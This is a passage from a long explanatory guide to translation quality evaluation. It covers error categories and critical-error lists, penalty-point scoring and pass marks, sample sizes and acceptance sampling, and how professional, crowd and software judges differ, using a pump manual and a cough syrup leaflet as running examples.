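| "in the event that the cough has a duration of" | Style (awkward) | Minor | The sentence is slow to read, but the advice is intact |

The wrong unit changes the quantity itself, so it is not a locale convention error, which concerns how a quantity is written. "One teaspoon" would have been accurate, although the specification might still require millilitres because kitchen spoons vary in size.

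The two minor marks also depend on circumstances. If the box held both a syrup and a mixture for rubbing on the chest, the inconsistent term could be a major error or worse. If the evaluator found the last sentence acceptable but preferred a shorter one, the mark should be neutral.

Someone who read only the translation would probably complain about the last sentence. The sentence with the missing "not" is short, grammatical and clear, and nothing in its wording shows that it is wrong.

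### Lists of critical errors

A buyer who publishes raw machine translation may care only about the worst errors, and researchers have drawn up separate lists of these. *Findings of the WMT 2021 Shared Task on Quality Estimation* (Specia, Blain and colleagues, 2021) covers a competition in detecting them. It defines a critical error as a misleading change of meaning that may have consequences for health, safety, law, reputation, religion or money, and it lists five categories. The examples come from the translators' guidelines, Specia's *Critical error categories and examples*.

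| Category | Source text | Translation, put back into English |
|---|---|---|
| Names | "LG releases new smartphone" | "Samsung releases new smartphone" |
| Numbers, units, dates and times | "The meeting is at 8am" | "The meeting is at 8pm" |
| Negation and sentiment | "Don't buy this product!" | "Do buy this product!" |
| Health and safety | "Wash your hands, or you will catch the coronavirus" | "Shake hands, or you will catch the coronavirus" |
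| Toxicity (hate, violence or profanity) | "You're a band of brothers" | "You're a band of bastards" |

In MQM, almost all of these would be accuracy errors. The research list adds the kind of content each error damages, so an evaluator knows where to look. For example, someone checking the cough syrup leaflet could go through it once just to compare every number and every "not" with the original.

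The toxicity category also covers abuse that disappears in translation. A moderator who sees only a softened version could leave a threat online. Adding a threat that wasn't in the original can be worse. In *A Taxonomy and Study of Critical Errors in Machine Translation*, Al Sharou and Specia (2022) describe a Palestinian worker whom Israeli police arrested in 2017 after software translated his Arabic "good morning" as "attack them" in Hebrew.

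The guidelines also give examples of what not to mark. Abusive language that was already in the original is not an error. Neither is translating "0 Celsius" as "32 Fahrenheit", because the machine converted the number along with the unit.

The guidelines treat a wrong company name as critical regardless of the text's purpose. That makes sense in a notice to investors, but less so in casual conversation about phones. The categories are better used as a list of errors to look for, with the severity of each error based on the specification.

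In the 2021 data, the share of sentences in which at least two of three professional translators found a critical error ranged from 9% for Japanese to 28% for German. These figures are a poor guide to the error rate in a pump manual, because the sentences were comments by Wikipedia users, full of insults and names, translated by a 2020 model.

Al Sharou and Specia added a category for wrong instructions and one for other critical changes of meaning. They then tested the longer list on 100 English sentences, half of them chosen for features such as misspellings and offensive language. Google Translate, Bing and Systran translated the sentences into Chinese, Italian and Arabic, and three translators per language looked for critical errors. On average, the translators found such errors in 28 of the Chinese sentences, 31 of the Italian and about half of the Arabic.

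Most of these errors concerned toxicity. The translators hardly ever used the safety and number categories, partly because few sentences contained anything those categories could apply to. The study therefore gives some support to the toxicity category across languages, but it is a weak test of the categories a leaflet needs most. The translators also found it hard to ignore lesser errors, and some marked grammar or style errors as critical despite being told not to.

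For the next competition, described in *Findings of the WMT 2022 Shared Task on Quality Estimation*, Zerva, Blain and colleagues (2022) kept the categories for names, numbers and reversed meaning, added general ones for additions and deletions, and left out toxicity and safety. They used software to insert the errors into about 5% of the sentences in news translations. Using software made large amounts of data possible, but a program can swap a number much more easily than it can identify an error that could endanger a patient.

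Inserted errors also seem easier to find. Chopra, Sparrenberg and Sifa (2026), in *Towards Reliable Machine Translation*, trained a small GPT-4o model to detect critical errors. On a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.92 on the 2022 data, which had inserted errors, but only 0.51 on the 2021 data, where a real translation system had made the errors. They attribute the gap to clearer cues in the 2022 data and subtler changes of meaning in the 2021 data. Inconsistent labels may have contributed, since the translators in 2021 often disagreed.

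*SynCED-EnDe 2025* (2025), another collection of partly artificial errors, adds ratings for how obvious an error is, how severe it is and how much it depends on context. More schemes should rate obviousness, because readers are less likely to act on an error they notice. A patient who reads "take 5 kilometres of the syrup" will ask a pharmacist, but one who reads "5 teaspoons" may take the wrong dose.

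### A legal scheme

International organisations have their own reasons to grade errors, since treaties and rulings have legal effects. *Framework for Translation Quality Metrics* (Prieto Ramos, 2023) sets out a scheme for such texts from LETRINT, a research project at the University of Geneva. The scheme has 14 error types in three groups: accuracy; linguistic correctness and style; and "terminological and functional adequacy".

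Two of the accuracy types, "opposite meaning" and "incorrect data", resemble the negation and number categories in the WMT list. An evaluator using this scheme could record the leaflet's missing "not" and wrong unit as different types, whereas both are accuracy errors at MQM's top level.

The third group includes wording that is accurate and grammatical but wrong for the purpose. For example, a translator may translate a quoted passage well when they should have used the existing official translation. The scheme leaves out design and formatting.

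LETRINT has four levels of severity, but none is neutral. Prieto Ramos illustrates them with Spanish translations:

- Minor: a verb does not agree with its subject, but the meaning is obvious.
- Significant: the first of several references to a date has 2005 instead of 2004.
- Major: a definition of the organisations subject to a law has non-profit bodies where the original has for-profit ones.
- Critical: a repayment of $870,941 in interest becomes $870.94 million.

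The extra level between minor and major is useful for errors like a wrong date, which changes the meaning but can be corrected by the reader from the rest of the text. The boundary of the critical level is less convincing. Reversing who is subject to a law is only a major error here, though a company regulated by that law might well consider it critical. Smartling's examples of critical errors include a missing negation in terms and conditions.

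Errors at the four severity levels carry penalties of one, two, three and five points, and a critical error can also disqualify the text. A translation with less than one penalty point per 1,000 words is excellent, and one with ten or more is unfit for any use. These bands apply to professional work for an institution. Prieto Ramos acknowledges that a poor translation may still meet basic informal needs.

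Assessors deduct points only once for an accuracy or terminology error that is repeated in the same text. This is fair to a translator who misunderstood one term and used it forty times, but when a medicine leaflet repeats a wrong dose, each occurrence is another chance for a patient to take it. Whatever the score, a buyer deciding whether to release the text should keep a list of every place the error occurs.

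### Errors by large language models

Recent studies of large language models show why an error count is not enough. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) applied MQM to translations of two works by the ancient Greek physician Galen. Evaluators found 170 errors for one work and 265 for the other, so by that count the second looks about one and a half times as bad.

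The two works differed much more in the severity of their errors. Critical errors made up 2.9% of the errors in the first work and 21.5% in the second, or about 5 versus 57. The second work was full of drug ingredients, anatomical terms and very rare words, and terminology accounted for three quarters of its errors. The models had trouble with the words that a doctor would need to get right. Many of these errors counted as both terminology and accuracy errors, which suggests that the two types are no easier to separate in practice than in their definitions.

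*From Outliers to Errors* (2026) examined translations from Pali, the language of early Buddhist scriptures. The most common major errors were omissions and cut-off passages, followed by wrong doctrinal terms, confusion over who did what to whom, additions and reversed negatives. The models differed widely. In the passages that had drifted furthest, Grok 4.3 had 48 major errors from omitted or cut-off text alone, while GPT-5.5 had nine major errors of all kinds.

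Ancient scriptures and medical treatises are harder to translate than most commercial texts, so these numbers would be a poor forecast for a pump manual. But the kinds of error are familiar, and a missing step or a confusion between the person who holds the valve and the person who opens it would do just as much damage in a workshop.

Omissions are awkward to mark because there are no words in the translation to highlight. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* has annotators highlight the lost words in the source text instead. Zerva and colleagues mark the next word in the translation, and the instructions in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* use the label "missing" instead of a location. Highlighting the source text is the most helpful method for an editor because it shows what to put back.

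### Errors already in the source text

If the Danish engineer typed the wrong pressure, a perfect Korean translation will repeat it, and this is not an accuracy error because the translation matches its source. An evaluator who notices the problem may mark it as neutral, since the translator is not at fault, but the wrong pressure could still injure a mechanic. The neutral level is suitable for deciding whether to pay the translator, but a firm deciding whether to release the manual should judge the error by the harm it could do.

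Some schemes account for problems in the source text. LILT, a maker of translation software, has an eighth error category called "Source". W3C's glossary lets evaluators record an error's root cause separately from its type and severity, and ISO says its guidance can also support the evaluation of source texts before translation.

Checking the source first helps because small slips in it can become large errors in translation. In Al Sharou and Specia's Arabic test, all three systems translated the capitalised verb in "what IS" as Islamic State. Because a full stop was missing from "I give up Thanks for ruining the Lion King pages", all three translated it to mean that the person had given up thanking. A human translator would probably have guessed what the writer meant.

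### Faults spread across a document

An evaluator who marks errors one sentence at a time can miss errors that show only when sentences are read together. A manual may use three names for the same valve, each acceptable on its own, or a pronoun that refers to the pump in the Danish text may seem to refer to the motor in the Korean.

W3C uses the term "extrasegmental" for features such as cohesion, the grammatical links between sentences, and coherence, which lets the reader make sense of the text as a whole. ISO 5060 has an annex on both. LETRINT has an error type for terms that vary without good reason, and evaluators are meant to consider the whole text when judging its adequacy group.

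These additions help only if the evaluator sees the document. In a sample of scattered sentences, the three names for the valve may never appear together. For a manual, it is safer to check complete chapters and to ask the evaluator for a short overall judgement as well as the marks.

### Fluent wording that hides a changed meaning

The missing "not" in the leaflet is easy to classify but hard to notice. Arnejšek and Unk (2020), in *Multidimensional assessment of the eTranslation output for English–Slovene*, report that when translators at the European Commission began to use neural machine translation, the engine sometimes left out a negative and so reversed the meaning. It also turned "requirements on SMEs" (small and medium-sized firms) into "requirements of SMEs", which changes who has to meet them. Arnejšek and Unk's colleagues trusted the neural engine more than the older one, which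 could lead them to overlook such mistakes.

A fluent translation can mislead even people whose job is to find critical errors. Some of the disagreements in the study by Al Sharou and Specia arose because annotators had read a fluent translation without checking it against the original. ISO guards against this by defining evaluation as a bilingual examination, but a tired evaluator may still read only the translation. One practical remedy is to have evaluators read the source sentence first and decide what the translation must contain, so that the translation's wording is less likely to sway them.

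## Scoring a sample and setting a pass mark

An evaluator produces a list of the errors in a translation, but the firm needs to know whether the translation is good enough to use. A scoring formula converts the list into a number, which the firm compares with a pass mark to decide. The arithmetic is easy, but it is harder to justify the figures used in it and to know how much text an evaluator must read before the result is meaningful.

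### Penalty points

Every error costs penalty points: the weight of its type times a multiplier for its severity. MQM's default multipliers are 0 for a neutral error, 1 for a minor one, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one. The default weight of every error type is 1. Adding up the points for the whole sample gives the penalty total:

> penalty total = sum of (number of errors × severity multiplier × type weight)

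*Automatic Calculation & Follow-Up Stage* (2025), part of the same MQM tutorial as *Preliminary Stage*, includes an example with unequal weights. Ten minor errors of ordinary weight add ten penalty points, and two major errors of a type with double weight add 20, so the two major errors account for two thirds of the total.

To compare samples of different lengths, the evaluator converts the total into a rate:

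> points per 1,000 words = penalty total ÷ words checked × 1,000

According to Lommel and colleagues, evaluators usually count the words of the source text, though ISO 5060 also permits counting characters or lines. The pump maker should count Danish words throughout, because the Korean text may have a quite different number of words, which would change the rate for the same errors.

Suppose an evaluator checks 2,000 words of the pump manual and finds four minor errors and one major error. The penalty total is 4 × 1 + 1 × 5 = 9 points, or 4.5 points per 1,000 words.

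### Raw and calibrated scores

The raw score expresses the same result on a scale that ends at 100:

> raw score = 100 × (1 − penalty total ÷ words checked)

The pump sample scores 99.55. Lommel and colleagues describe the raw score as the error-free portion of the text. This is only loosely true, since a critical error lowers the score as much as 25 faulty words would, even if the error is one missing "not".

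Raw scores are awkward because nearly all of them lie just below 100. In two examples from Lommel and colleagues, a buyer of legal translation might accept five error points per 1,000 words, a raw score of 99.5, and a buyer of technical help that users write for each other might accept 28 points, or 97.2. Only 2.3 separates a very strict standard from a very relaxed one, so it is easy to choose a pass mark that sounds strict but isn't. Lingotek's *Scoring Configuration*, the documentation of a translation management system, gives an example pass mark of 95 per 1,000 words, which allows 50 points. That is ten times the legal buyer's tolerance and would let through ten major errors in about four pages.

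The calibrated score stretches the scale, so that a text exactly at its tolerance gets a pass mark that people find natural, such as 85:

> calibrated score = 100 − points per 1,000 words × (100 − pass mark) ÷ tolerance

With a pass mark of 85 and the legal tolerance of 5, each point per 1,000 words lowers the calibrated score by 15 ÷ 5 = 3. The pump sample scores 100 − 4.5 × 3 = 86.5 and passes. It would also have passed on the raw scale, with 99.55 against 99.5, because calibration changes the score but not whether a sample passes.

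### One critical error

If one of the four minor errors had been critical, the penalty total would rise to 3 + 5 + 25 = 33 points, or 16.5 per 1,000 words.

| Errors in 2,000 words | Points per 1,000 | Raw score | Legal tolerance (5) | Help tolerance (28) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minor, 1 major | 4.5 | 99.55 | 86.5, pass | 97.6, pass |
| 3 minor, 1 major, 1 critical | 16.5 | 98.35 | 50.5, fail | 91.2, pass |

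The second sample fails as a legal text but passes comfortably as a help text. If the critical error tells someone to press a swollen battery flat, a score of 91.2 is absurd. A help text of this length could pass even with two critical errors and six minor ones.

The legal tolerance can also let a serious error through. A critical error adds 25 penalty points, which is exactly five per 1,000 words in a 5,000-word sample. A contract that long would therefore pass with one reversed obligation and no other mistakes, because the penalty is divided by the sample's word count.

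This is why many schemes automatically fail a text for a critical error. The rule is even more necessary when the multipliers are closer together. In Prieto Ramos's scheme, where a critical error carries only five points, the second sample would have 5.5 points per 1,000 words. If evaluators had no option to disqualify it, the text would count as "borderline", which means usable for some purposes. Because an automatic fail lets a single mark decide the result, a second evaluator should confirm that mark before the firm rejects the job.

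The table also shows that calibrated scores can mislead. The help text has a critical error and scores 91.2, while the legal text has none and scores 86.5. A manager who saw only the scores might think the help text was the better translation. Lommel and colleagues present comparability across kinds of content as an advantage of calibration, but the manager can compare only how close each text is to its own limit.

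### What justifies 1, 5 and 25

Under the default multipliers, five spelling slips count as much as one seriously misleading sentence, and 25 count as much as a fivefold overdose. Lommel and colleagues want the steps between severity levels to grow exponentially to reflect the growing risk, but they do not derive 5 or 25 from any measurement of harm.

There is some evidence for using a multiplier of 5 for major errors. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Freitag, Foster and colleagues had professional translators mark the output of machine translation systems and human translators, then tried multipliers from 1 to 10 for major errors while keeping minor errors at 1. A multiplier of 5 gave the best balance between ranking the systems stably and telling them apart. This is a good reason to use 5 in a competition, but it doesn't directly show whether a manual is fit to ship.

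A second piece of evidence, closer to how people judge, comes from *Error Span Annotation* (2024), which tested the evaluation format of that name on English–German translations. The annotators' overall scores fitted their error marks best when a major error counted 4.8 times as much as a minor one, so evaluators apparently do feel that a major error is about five times as bad. However, their error marks explain only part of their impressions. The number of major errors in a passage had a correlation of −0.52 with its overall score, and the number of minor errors only −0.20.

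Neither study supports the 25. The annotators in *Error Span Annotation* had no critical level, and Freitag and colleagues dropped that level because its definition depends heavily on context, so they expected the marks to be subjective. They did use 25, but for a passage too garbled to mark error by error.

*Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* (2024) includes a direct comparison of multipliers, using translations of emotional posts by internet users. It measured how stable the rankings were over 1,000 repeated calculations, where 1 would be perfect stability. Multipliers of 1, 5 and 10 scored 0.27, while 1, 5 and 25 scored only 0.05. The difference may be mostly noise, because 1, 3 and 9 also scored only 0.05, although they hardly differ from 1, 5 and 10.

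Other researchers adopt the numbers by convention. *LQM* (2026), a new error scheme built on linguistic levels, takes its penalty weights of 1, 5 and 25 and its raw score formula from the original MQM work of 2014. Under that formula, one critical error in a single sentence of 25 words or fewer reduces the score to zero. That may be a fair score for the sentence, but it depends on the choice of 25 as the weight for a critical error.

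The choice of weights affects pass marks more than broad comparisons. *Machine interpreting competitiveness* (2026) compares machine interpreting systems with 26 human outputs and repeats the calculation with major errors worth three, five and ten minor ones, and with minor errors left out. One system beat 21 or 22 of the human outputs on one prepared text under every weighting, and between 15 and 22 on another, depending on the weighting. It always did well on prepared speech and badly on unprepared speech, so the main finding did not change. The pump sample's result is more sensitive to the weighting. If a major error counted for three points, the sample would have 3.5 points per 1,000 words. If it counted for ten, the sample would have seven and fail the legal tolerance.

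Lommel and colleagues quote an institution that took more care than most over its scoring. Its evaluators had marked errors for years but decided by overall judgement whether a translation was acceptable. Some translations with two or three errors had failed, and some with twenty had passed. The institution calculated how many errors, on average, separated a pass from a fail, tried several sets of weights and multipliers, and kept the set whose results came closest to the evaluators' past decisions. It then tested this set on live translations and asked the evaluators whether each result matched their own judgement. Multipliers chosen this way at least reproduce decisions that experienced people made about the same kind of text. A pump maker with a file of old reviews could do the same on a smaller scale.

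Even with well-chosen multipliers, no number of spelling errors is equivalent to a mistranslation that causes an overdose. Points are suitable for errors that differ in degree, while the automatic fail is for errors that differ in kind.

### Choosing the tolerance

The tolerances of 5 and 28 are illustrations, and no study established them as the right limits for legal or help texts. Lommel and colleagues suggest asking the people involved how many minor errors they would still accept in 1,000 words, and how many major ones. In their main example, the answers are ten minor or two major, so the tolerance is ten points.

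The method works here because the two answers happen to agree at five to one. But in the chapter on pressure, the pump maker might accept ten minor errors per 1,000 words and no major ones. A single tolerance of ten points wouldn't work, because it would also allow two major errors. The firm would need a separate limit for major errors, as it does for critical errors.

It should also fix all these numbers before the evaluator starts. With a tolerance of 4 instead of 5, the pump sample would fail, and a manager who has already seen the score may be tempted to pick whichever tolerance gives the result they want. Smartling lets customers change the multipliers and the tolerance only until they publish a scoring scheme.

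### A limit that tightens with length

A fixed error rate treats one error on one page and twenty errors on twenty pages as equally bad, but evaluators apparently do not. A large buyer of translations told Lommel and colleagues that its evaluators might fail a one-page sample for a single major mistranslation, but would not accept seven in a seven-page sample and would prefer to fail it at three or four. The buyer had found its own scores too harsh on very short samples and too lenient on very long ones.

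Gladkoff, Han and Gasova (2025), in *Non-Linear Scoring Model for Translation Quality Evaluation*, replace the fixed rate with a curve:

> E(x) = a ln(1 + bx)

Here x is the number of words checked, E(x) is the maximum number of penalty points allowed in the sample, and ln is the natural logarithm. The number a sets the general level of the curve, and b determines how soon it flattens. Two judgements about acceptable scores determine both values. For example, accepting two points in 250 words and five in 1,000 gives a = 3.688 and b = 0.00288.

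| Words checked | Limit at a fixed 5 per 1,000 | Limit on the curve |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.25 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 5.0 |
| 2,000 | 10 | 7.0 |
| 5,000 | 25 | 10.1 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 12.5 |

The curve allows about seven penalty points in 2,000 words, so the first pump sample, which has nine, now fails. Its calibrated score drops from 86.5 to 80.8, although the translation is unchanged. A single critical error, which counts for 25 points, would exceed the limit in any sample shorter than about 300,000 words.

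The choice between the two rules hardly matters when samples are similar in length. With these values, a fixed rate set at 1,000 words stays within 20% of the curve for samples of 579 to 1,460 words.

The evidence for the curve comes from quality managers at three large institutions. Gladkoff, Han and Gasova asked them how many minor errors they would accept in texts of various lengths up to 20 pages, at 250 words a page. They told the managers to answer by intuition, without calculating. They also shuffled the lengths, hid earlier answers and repeated two questions. In all three institutions, the acceptable number of errors rose more slowly than the length of the text.

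The answers from one institution were two errors in two pages, three in three, four in four, five in five, six in seven, seven in ten and eight in twenty. The logarithmic curve accounts for 94.5% of the variation in these answers, and a strictly proportional rule for only 4.4%. The proportional rule is a weak comparison, though, because a straight line that does not have to start at zero would account for about 78%. The answers support a stricter limit for long texts, but they are exactly proportional up to five pages, so they do not support the curve's extra leniency towards short ones.

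In *Rethinking LQE Metrics*, Pantcheva analysed about 8,000 reviews in more than 30 languages from a single project. The reviewers had marked errors and rated their overall experience of the text. In samples of 2,000 to 4,000 words, a rating of 80 corresponded to about eight points per 1,000 words. In samples of under 500 words, it corresponded to about 15.

These ratings come from real reviews rather than a questionnaire, and they also suggest that reviewers tolerate a lower error rate in longer samples. But 84% of the samples were around 1,000 words long, so the comparison between lengths depends on the other 16%. Part of the gap may also be arithmetic, since a single major error in a 300-word sample amounts to nearly 17 points per 1,000 words. Pantcheva also noticed that reviewers in some cultures gave surprisingly high ratings because open criticism seems rude there. The reviews suggest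 that tolerance falls less steeply with length than the curve in the table does. The error rate that went with a rating of 80 roughly halved between the shortest and the longest samples, whereas the curve's limit falls from 7.7 points per 1,000 words in a 300-word sample to 2.8 in a 3,000-word sample.

It is less clear why evaluators forgive fewer errors per page in longer texts. Lommel and colleagues suggest priming, in which someone who has met several errors becomes more alert to the next. Gladkoff, Han and Gasova add an analogy with the Weber–Fechner law, under which people notice a given increase less when there is already a lot of something, as with one more candle in a bright room. But this seems to imply the opposite, because if each further error bothered people less, they should forgive more errors per page in a long text.

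This evidence comes from managers reporting what they thought they would accept and from reviewers who were checking translations for a living. It doesn't show how readers respond, and Gladkoff, Han and Gasova themselves call for controlled experiments and a wider range of respondents. A Korean mechanic who looks up one page of a 200-page manual doesn't build up the irritation of someone who has read the first 40 pages. He needs a low error rate on that page. Harm may well be proportional to the number of errors, since twice as many wrong pressure values give mechanics about twice as many chances to get hurt.

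The curve also causes trouble when a firm checks only part of a text. If the manual has a steady three points per 1,000 words, a 2,000-word sample will have about six points and pass, while a 3,000-word sample will have about nine and fail, because the limit at that length is 8.4. This gives the supplier a reason to ask for small samples. A firm that uses the curve should either apply it to texts that the evaluator checks in full or fix the sample length in advance. Pantcheva advises reviewing samples about as long as the texts that users normally read, which for a manual may be a page or two at a time. A firm can do this by setting the limit for that length and checking enough such passages to get a reliable average.

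### How much text to check

When an evaluator reads only a sample, the score is an estimate for the whole text, and a very short sample gives a very poor estimate. Suppose a translation averages one minor error per 250-word page. That is four points per 1,000 words, a pass under the legal tolerance. If the errors fall at random, about 37% of the pages have none and about 26% have two or more. A page with two minor errors scores eight points per 1,000 words, so a firm that judged the translation by one random page would wrongly reject it about a quarter of the time.

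For this reason, *Preliminary Stage* rules out ordinary scoring for samples under 250 words. The American Translators Association does grade passages of about that length in its certification exam, but according to Lommel and colleagues, it compensates for their shortness with a second passage and a second grader. Only the second passage makes the result depend less on luck, since the second grader can only catch the first grader's mistakes.

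Gladkoff, Sorokina and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Uncertainty in Translation Quality Evaluation (TQE)*, calculated how the uncertainty shrinks as the sample grows. If p is the share of sentences with an error and n is the number of sentences checked, then the margin on either side of the estimate, at 95% confidence, is:

> margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

They applied this to a very good translation with about one error per page, or seven errors per 100 sentences.

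| Text checked | Likely range, in errors per 100 sentences |
|---|---|
| 1 page (15 sentences) | 0 to 19 |
| 10 pages (150 sentences) | 3 to 11 |
| 42 pages (625 sentences) | 5 to 9 |
| 166 pages (2,500 sentences) | 6 to 8 |

Their best-known result, that a reliable score takes more than 200 sentences or roughly 3,500 words, comes from a different calculation. They simulated how much post-editors change machine output and found that the uncertainty grew rapidly in samples below that size. The margin of error shrinks gradually as the sample grows, with no threshold at 200 sentences, and halving it always takes four times as much text. At seven errors per 100 sentences, a 200-sentence sample still has a margin of about 3.5, or half the error rate.

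Lommel and colleagues cite the 200-sentence result and warn that even 2,000 words leave considerable uncertainty, yet they consider ordinary scoring suitable from about 300 words. They seem to accept the lower figure because few firms will pay an expert to mark 3,500 words of every job.

If errors occur independently of each other, the standard deviation of a penalty total is roughly the square root of the sum of the squared penalties. For the pump sample, with four minor errors and one major error, that is √(4 × 1² + 5²), or about 5.4 points. The 95% margin is nearly 11 points either way on a penalty total of nine. With a calibrated score of 86.5, the true score could be anywhere from about 71 to 100.

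Most of this uncertainty comes from the one major error. Another 2,000 words of the same manual might contain no major errors and score 94, or contain two and score 79. High multipliers make the score more sensitive to the errors that matter, but those errors are also the rarest, so the score depends more on which pages the evaluator happened to read. Gladkoff, Sorokina and colleagues propose printing the margin on every scorecard. A firm would then see that a result this close to the pass mark is inconclusive and that the evaluator should read more.

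### Errors that come in clusters

These calculations assume that errors are spread evenly through the text, which Gladkoff, Sorokina and colleagues call the best case. If errors cluster, the evaluator needs a much larger sample to find the clusters and may have to check the whole text.

Machine translation errors seem to cluster. In the data of Freitag and colleagues, human translations from English into German were about equally good in every document. Machine translations were nearly as good in some documents and far worse in others. The different systems had trouble with the same documents, so the difficulty must lie largely in the source text. If one engine translates a chapter badly, the next one probably will too, so a buyer can plan to check that chapter more thoroughly.

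Clustering also affects how an evaluator should pick the sample. Freitag and colleagues simulated different ways of choosing 900 passages to mark. They got the most accurate scores for whole systems by taking three consecutive sentences from each document and covering as many documents as possible. Ten consecutive pages from the pump manual would be a poor sample because they might all come from the easy chapter on storage.

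Scattered extracts can hide inconsistent terms, so the pump maker could have the evaluator read the chapters on pressure and electricity in full and take short extracts from all the others. The pump maker should then score the two parts separately, because a sample that deliberately includes all the chapters on hazards no longer represents the whole manual.

### Accepting or rejecting a batch

Manufacturers faced the same problem with goods they could not inspect one by one. In acceptance sampling, an inspector draws a number of items at random from a batch and accepts the batch if no more than a set number are defective. *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter, defines a plan entirely by the sample size and the number of defective items allowed. The buyer and seller base the plan on an acceptance quality limit, the highest defect rate they agree to regard as satisfactory.

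The main standard is ISO 2859. Its first part, *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), is meant to make producers stay within the limit for fear of having batches rejected, and to cap the buyer's risk of accepting an occasional bad batch. In January 2026, ISO replaced the 1999 edition and added procedures for skip-lot sampling, in which only some batches from a supplier with a good record are inspected.

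A US regulation on containers, reproduced on the website CustomsMobile, includes a sampling plan for a limit of 0.25 defects per 100 items. The inspector checks 500 containers and accepts the batch only if three or fewer are defective. A firm with 20,000 machine-translated help articles could use this plan by checking 500 articles and counting an article as defective if it contains a critical error.

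If exactly 0.25% of the articles are defective, the batch has about a 96% chance of passing. That fits *7 CFR Part 43* of the Code of Federal Regulations, under which batches exactly at the limit pass about 95% of the time. But if 1% are defective, four times the limit, the batch still has a 27% chance of passing. The chance falls to 1% only when around 2% are defective. A buyer who hears that a batch "passed at 0.25%" could easily believe that the true defect rate is no higher than that.

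The same regulation also has a two-stage plan that can require fewer checks. The inspector first checks 228 containers, accepting the batch if none is defective and rejecting it if three or more are. If one or two are defective, the inspector checks more containers before deciding. Translation buyers could do the same with scores, paying for a second sample only when the first score is close to the pass mark.

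Lommel and colleagues recommend this kind of statistical quality control for translation samples of less than a page, but leave the details to ISO's tables. A buyer can use the tables to see how likely a wrong decision is, which a score of 86.5 alone doesn't show, although a 200-word sample still provides limited information.

### When evaluators find no critical errors

A plan that tolerates three defects in 500 may be acceptable for dented containers. For medicine leaflets, a buyer would insist on none. The chance that a batch passes such a plan follows from the general formula in OriginLab's *Algorithm for Acceptance Sampling Analysis*. If a share p of the documents have a critical error, the chance that n random documents are all free of them is:

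> (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose evaluators check 300 documents and find no critical errors. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be only about 5% (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). The firm can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%, but it cannot rule out a rate just under that. Among 20,000 help articles, that rate would mean nearly 200 with a critical error.

Statisticians call the general version the rule of three. After n clean documents, the upper limit for the rate is about 3 ÷ n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

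| Documents checked, none with a critical error | Rate the firm can rule out, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 300 | Above 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | Above 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 |

To show that fewer than one document in 10,000 has a critical error, evaluators would have to check about 30,000 documents and find no critical errors. At five minutes each, that would take 2,500 hours. The firm with 20,000 articles doesn't have enough for this test, and evaluators who checked them all could have corrected them in the process.

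If the evaluators find one critical error in 300 documents, the upper limit rises from 1% to about 1.6%. The documents also have to be a random sample of the ones the firm wants to judge. Finding no critical errors in 300 help articles is no evidence about medicine leaflets. If the supplier changes its translation engine, the firm has to start the count again.

The rule also assumes that evaluators notice every critical error. If they miss one in five, finding none in 300 documents rules out only rates above 1.25%, and if they miss half, only rates above 2%.

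## Choosing human or software judges

A score depends on who marks the errors. The pump maker could hire a professional translator, ask its Korean distributor for help, pay crowd workers (people who do small tasks online) a little for each sentence, or run software that costs almost nothing per page. These judges find different errors and may rank two translations differently.

### Professionals and crowd workers

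For years, the WMT competition ranked many of its systems using ratings from crowd workers and researchers. In 2021, Freitag and colleagues checked those ratings by having professional translators judge the same translations. They used ten sets of English-to-German translations and ten sets of Chinese-to-English translations from the 2020 competition. People had written three of the German sets and two of the English ones, and machines had produced the rest.

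Six professionals worked on each language pair, and three of them marked each segment (a sentence or short passage) with the whole document in view. They highlighted up to five errors per segment. Major errors carried the usual penalty of five points and minor errors one point, except for minor punctuation errors, which carried 0.1.

The professionals ranked every human translation above every machine translation in both language pairs. The best human translation into German averaged 0.75 penalty points per segment, compared with 2.02 for the best machine translation. In the original WMT ranking, one human translation into German came last of ten, and the only rated human translation into English came last of nine.

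The German translation that came last was a paraphrase whose writers had deliberately moved as far as possible from the obvious wording. Freitag and colleagues think crowd workers favour literal translations because those are easier to rate. The raters of the English translations had also compared them with a reference translation instead of the Chinese original, so they may have marked down good translations for differing from the reference.

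The professionals' more detailed method could also explain the new ranking, but another comparison suggests that the choice of raters mattered. Crowd workers and a separate group of professionals rated the translations on the same 0-to-6 scale, and only the professionals ranked all the human translations first. A professional's quick rating may therefore be enough to choose between two translation engines, though it won't show an editor what to correct.

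Machine translation has improved since then. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (Popov, Negodin and colleagues, 2026), professional translators rated two machine translations from English to Russian above the human one for accuracy, but still rated the human one higher for fluency. The choice of judge probably matters more now than it did in 2020, because the remaining errors are becoming harder to spot.

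### The time a judge needs

Qualified judges also need enough time. In 2024, WMT's English-to-Russian raters spent a median of 34 seconds on each segment. Popov and colleagues had two other groups mark part of the same data. In-house evaluators with advanced English used Error Span Annotation, the same method as the WMT raters. Thirteen professional translators, chosen by tests and interviews, used a more detailed error form.

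| Judges | Median time per segment | Errors per segment | Major errors per segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMT raters | 34 seconds | 0.65 | 0.22 |
| In-house evaluators | 2.5 minutes | 3.34 | 1.68 |
| Professional translators | 6.3 minutes | 4.66 | 1.74 |

The in-house evaluators found five times as many errors as the WMT raters and nearly eight times as many major ones. The professionals took more than twice as long as the in-house evaluators, but most of the extra errors they found were minor. A buyer mainly concerned with serious errors might get most of the benefit from two or three minutes of careful review per segment. But the professionals and the in-house evaluators did not always mark the same errors, so the professionals may still have found serious ones that the others missed.

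A longer list of errors is not necessarily more accurate, and the study did not test whether readers would notice the additional errors. But the results show that a tolerance fits only the judges it was set for. If the pump maker set its limit of five points per 1,000 words for hurried raters and then hired careful ones, nearly every translation would fail.

### Newer ways of marking

WMT has continued to adjust its method. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of Error Span Annotation in which judges see several translations of the same document side by side. Professional translators judged English–Japanese translations from the 2025 competition.

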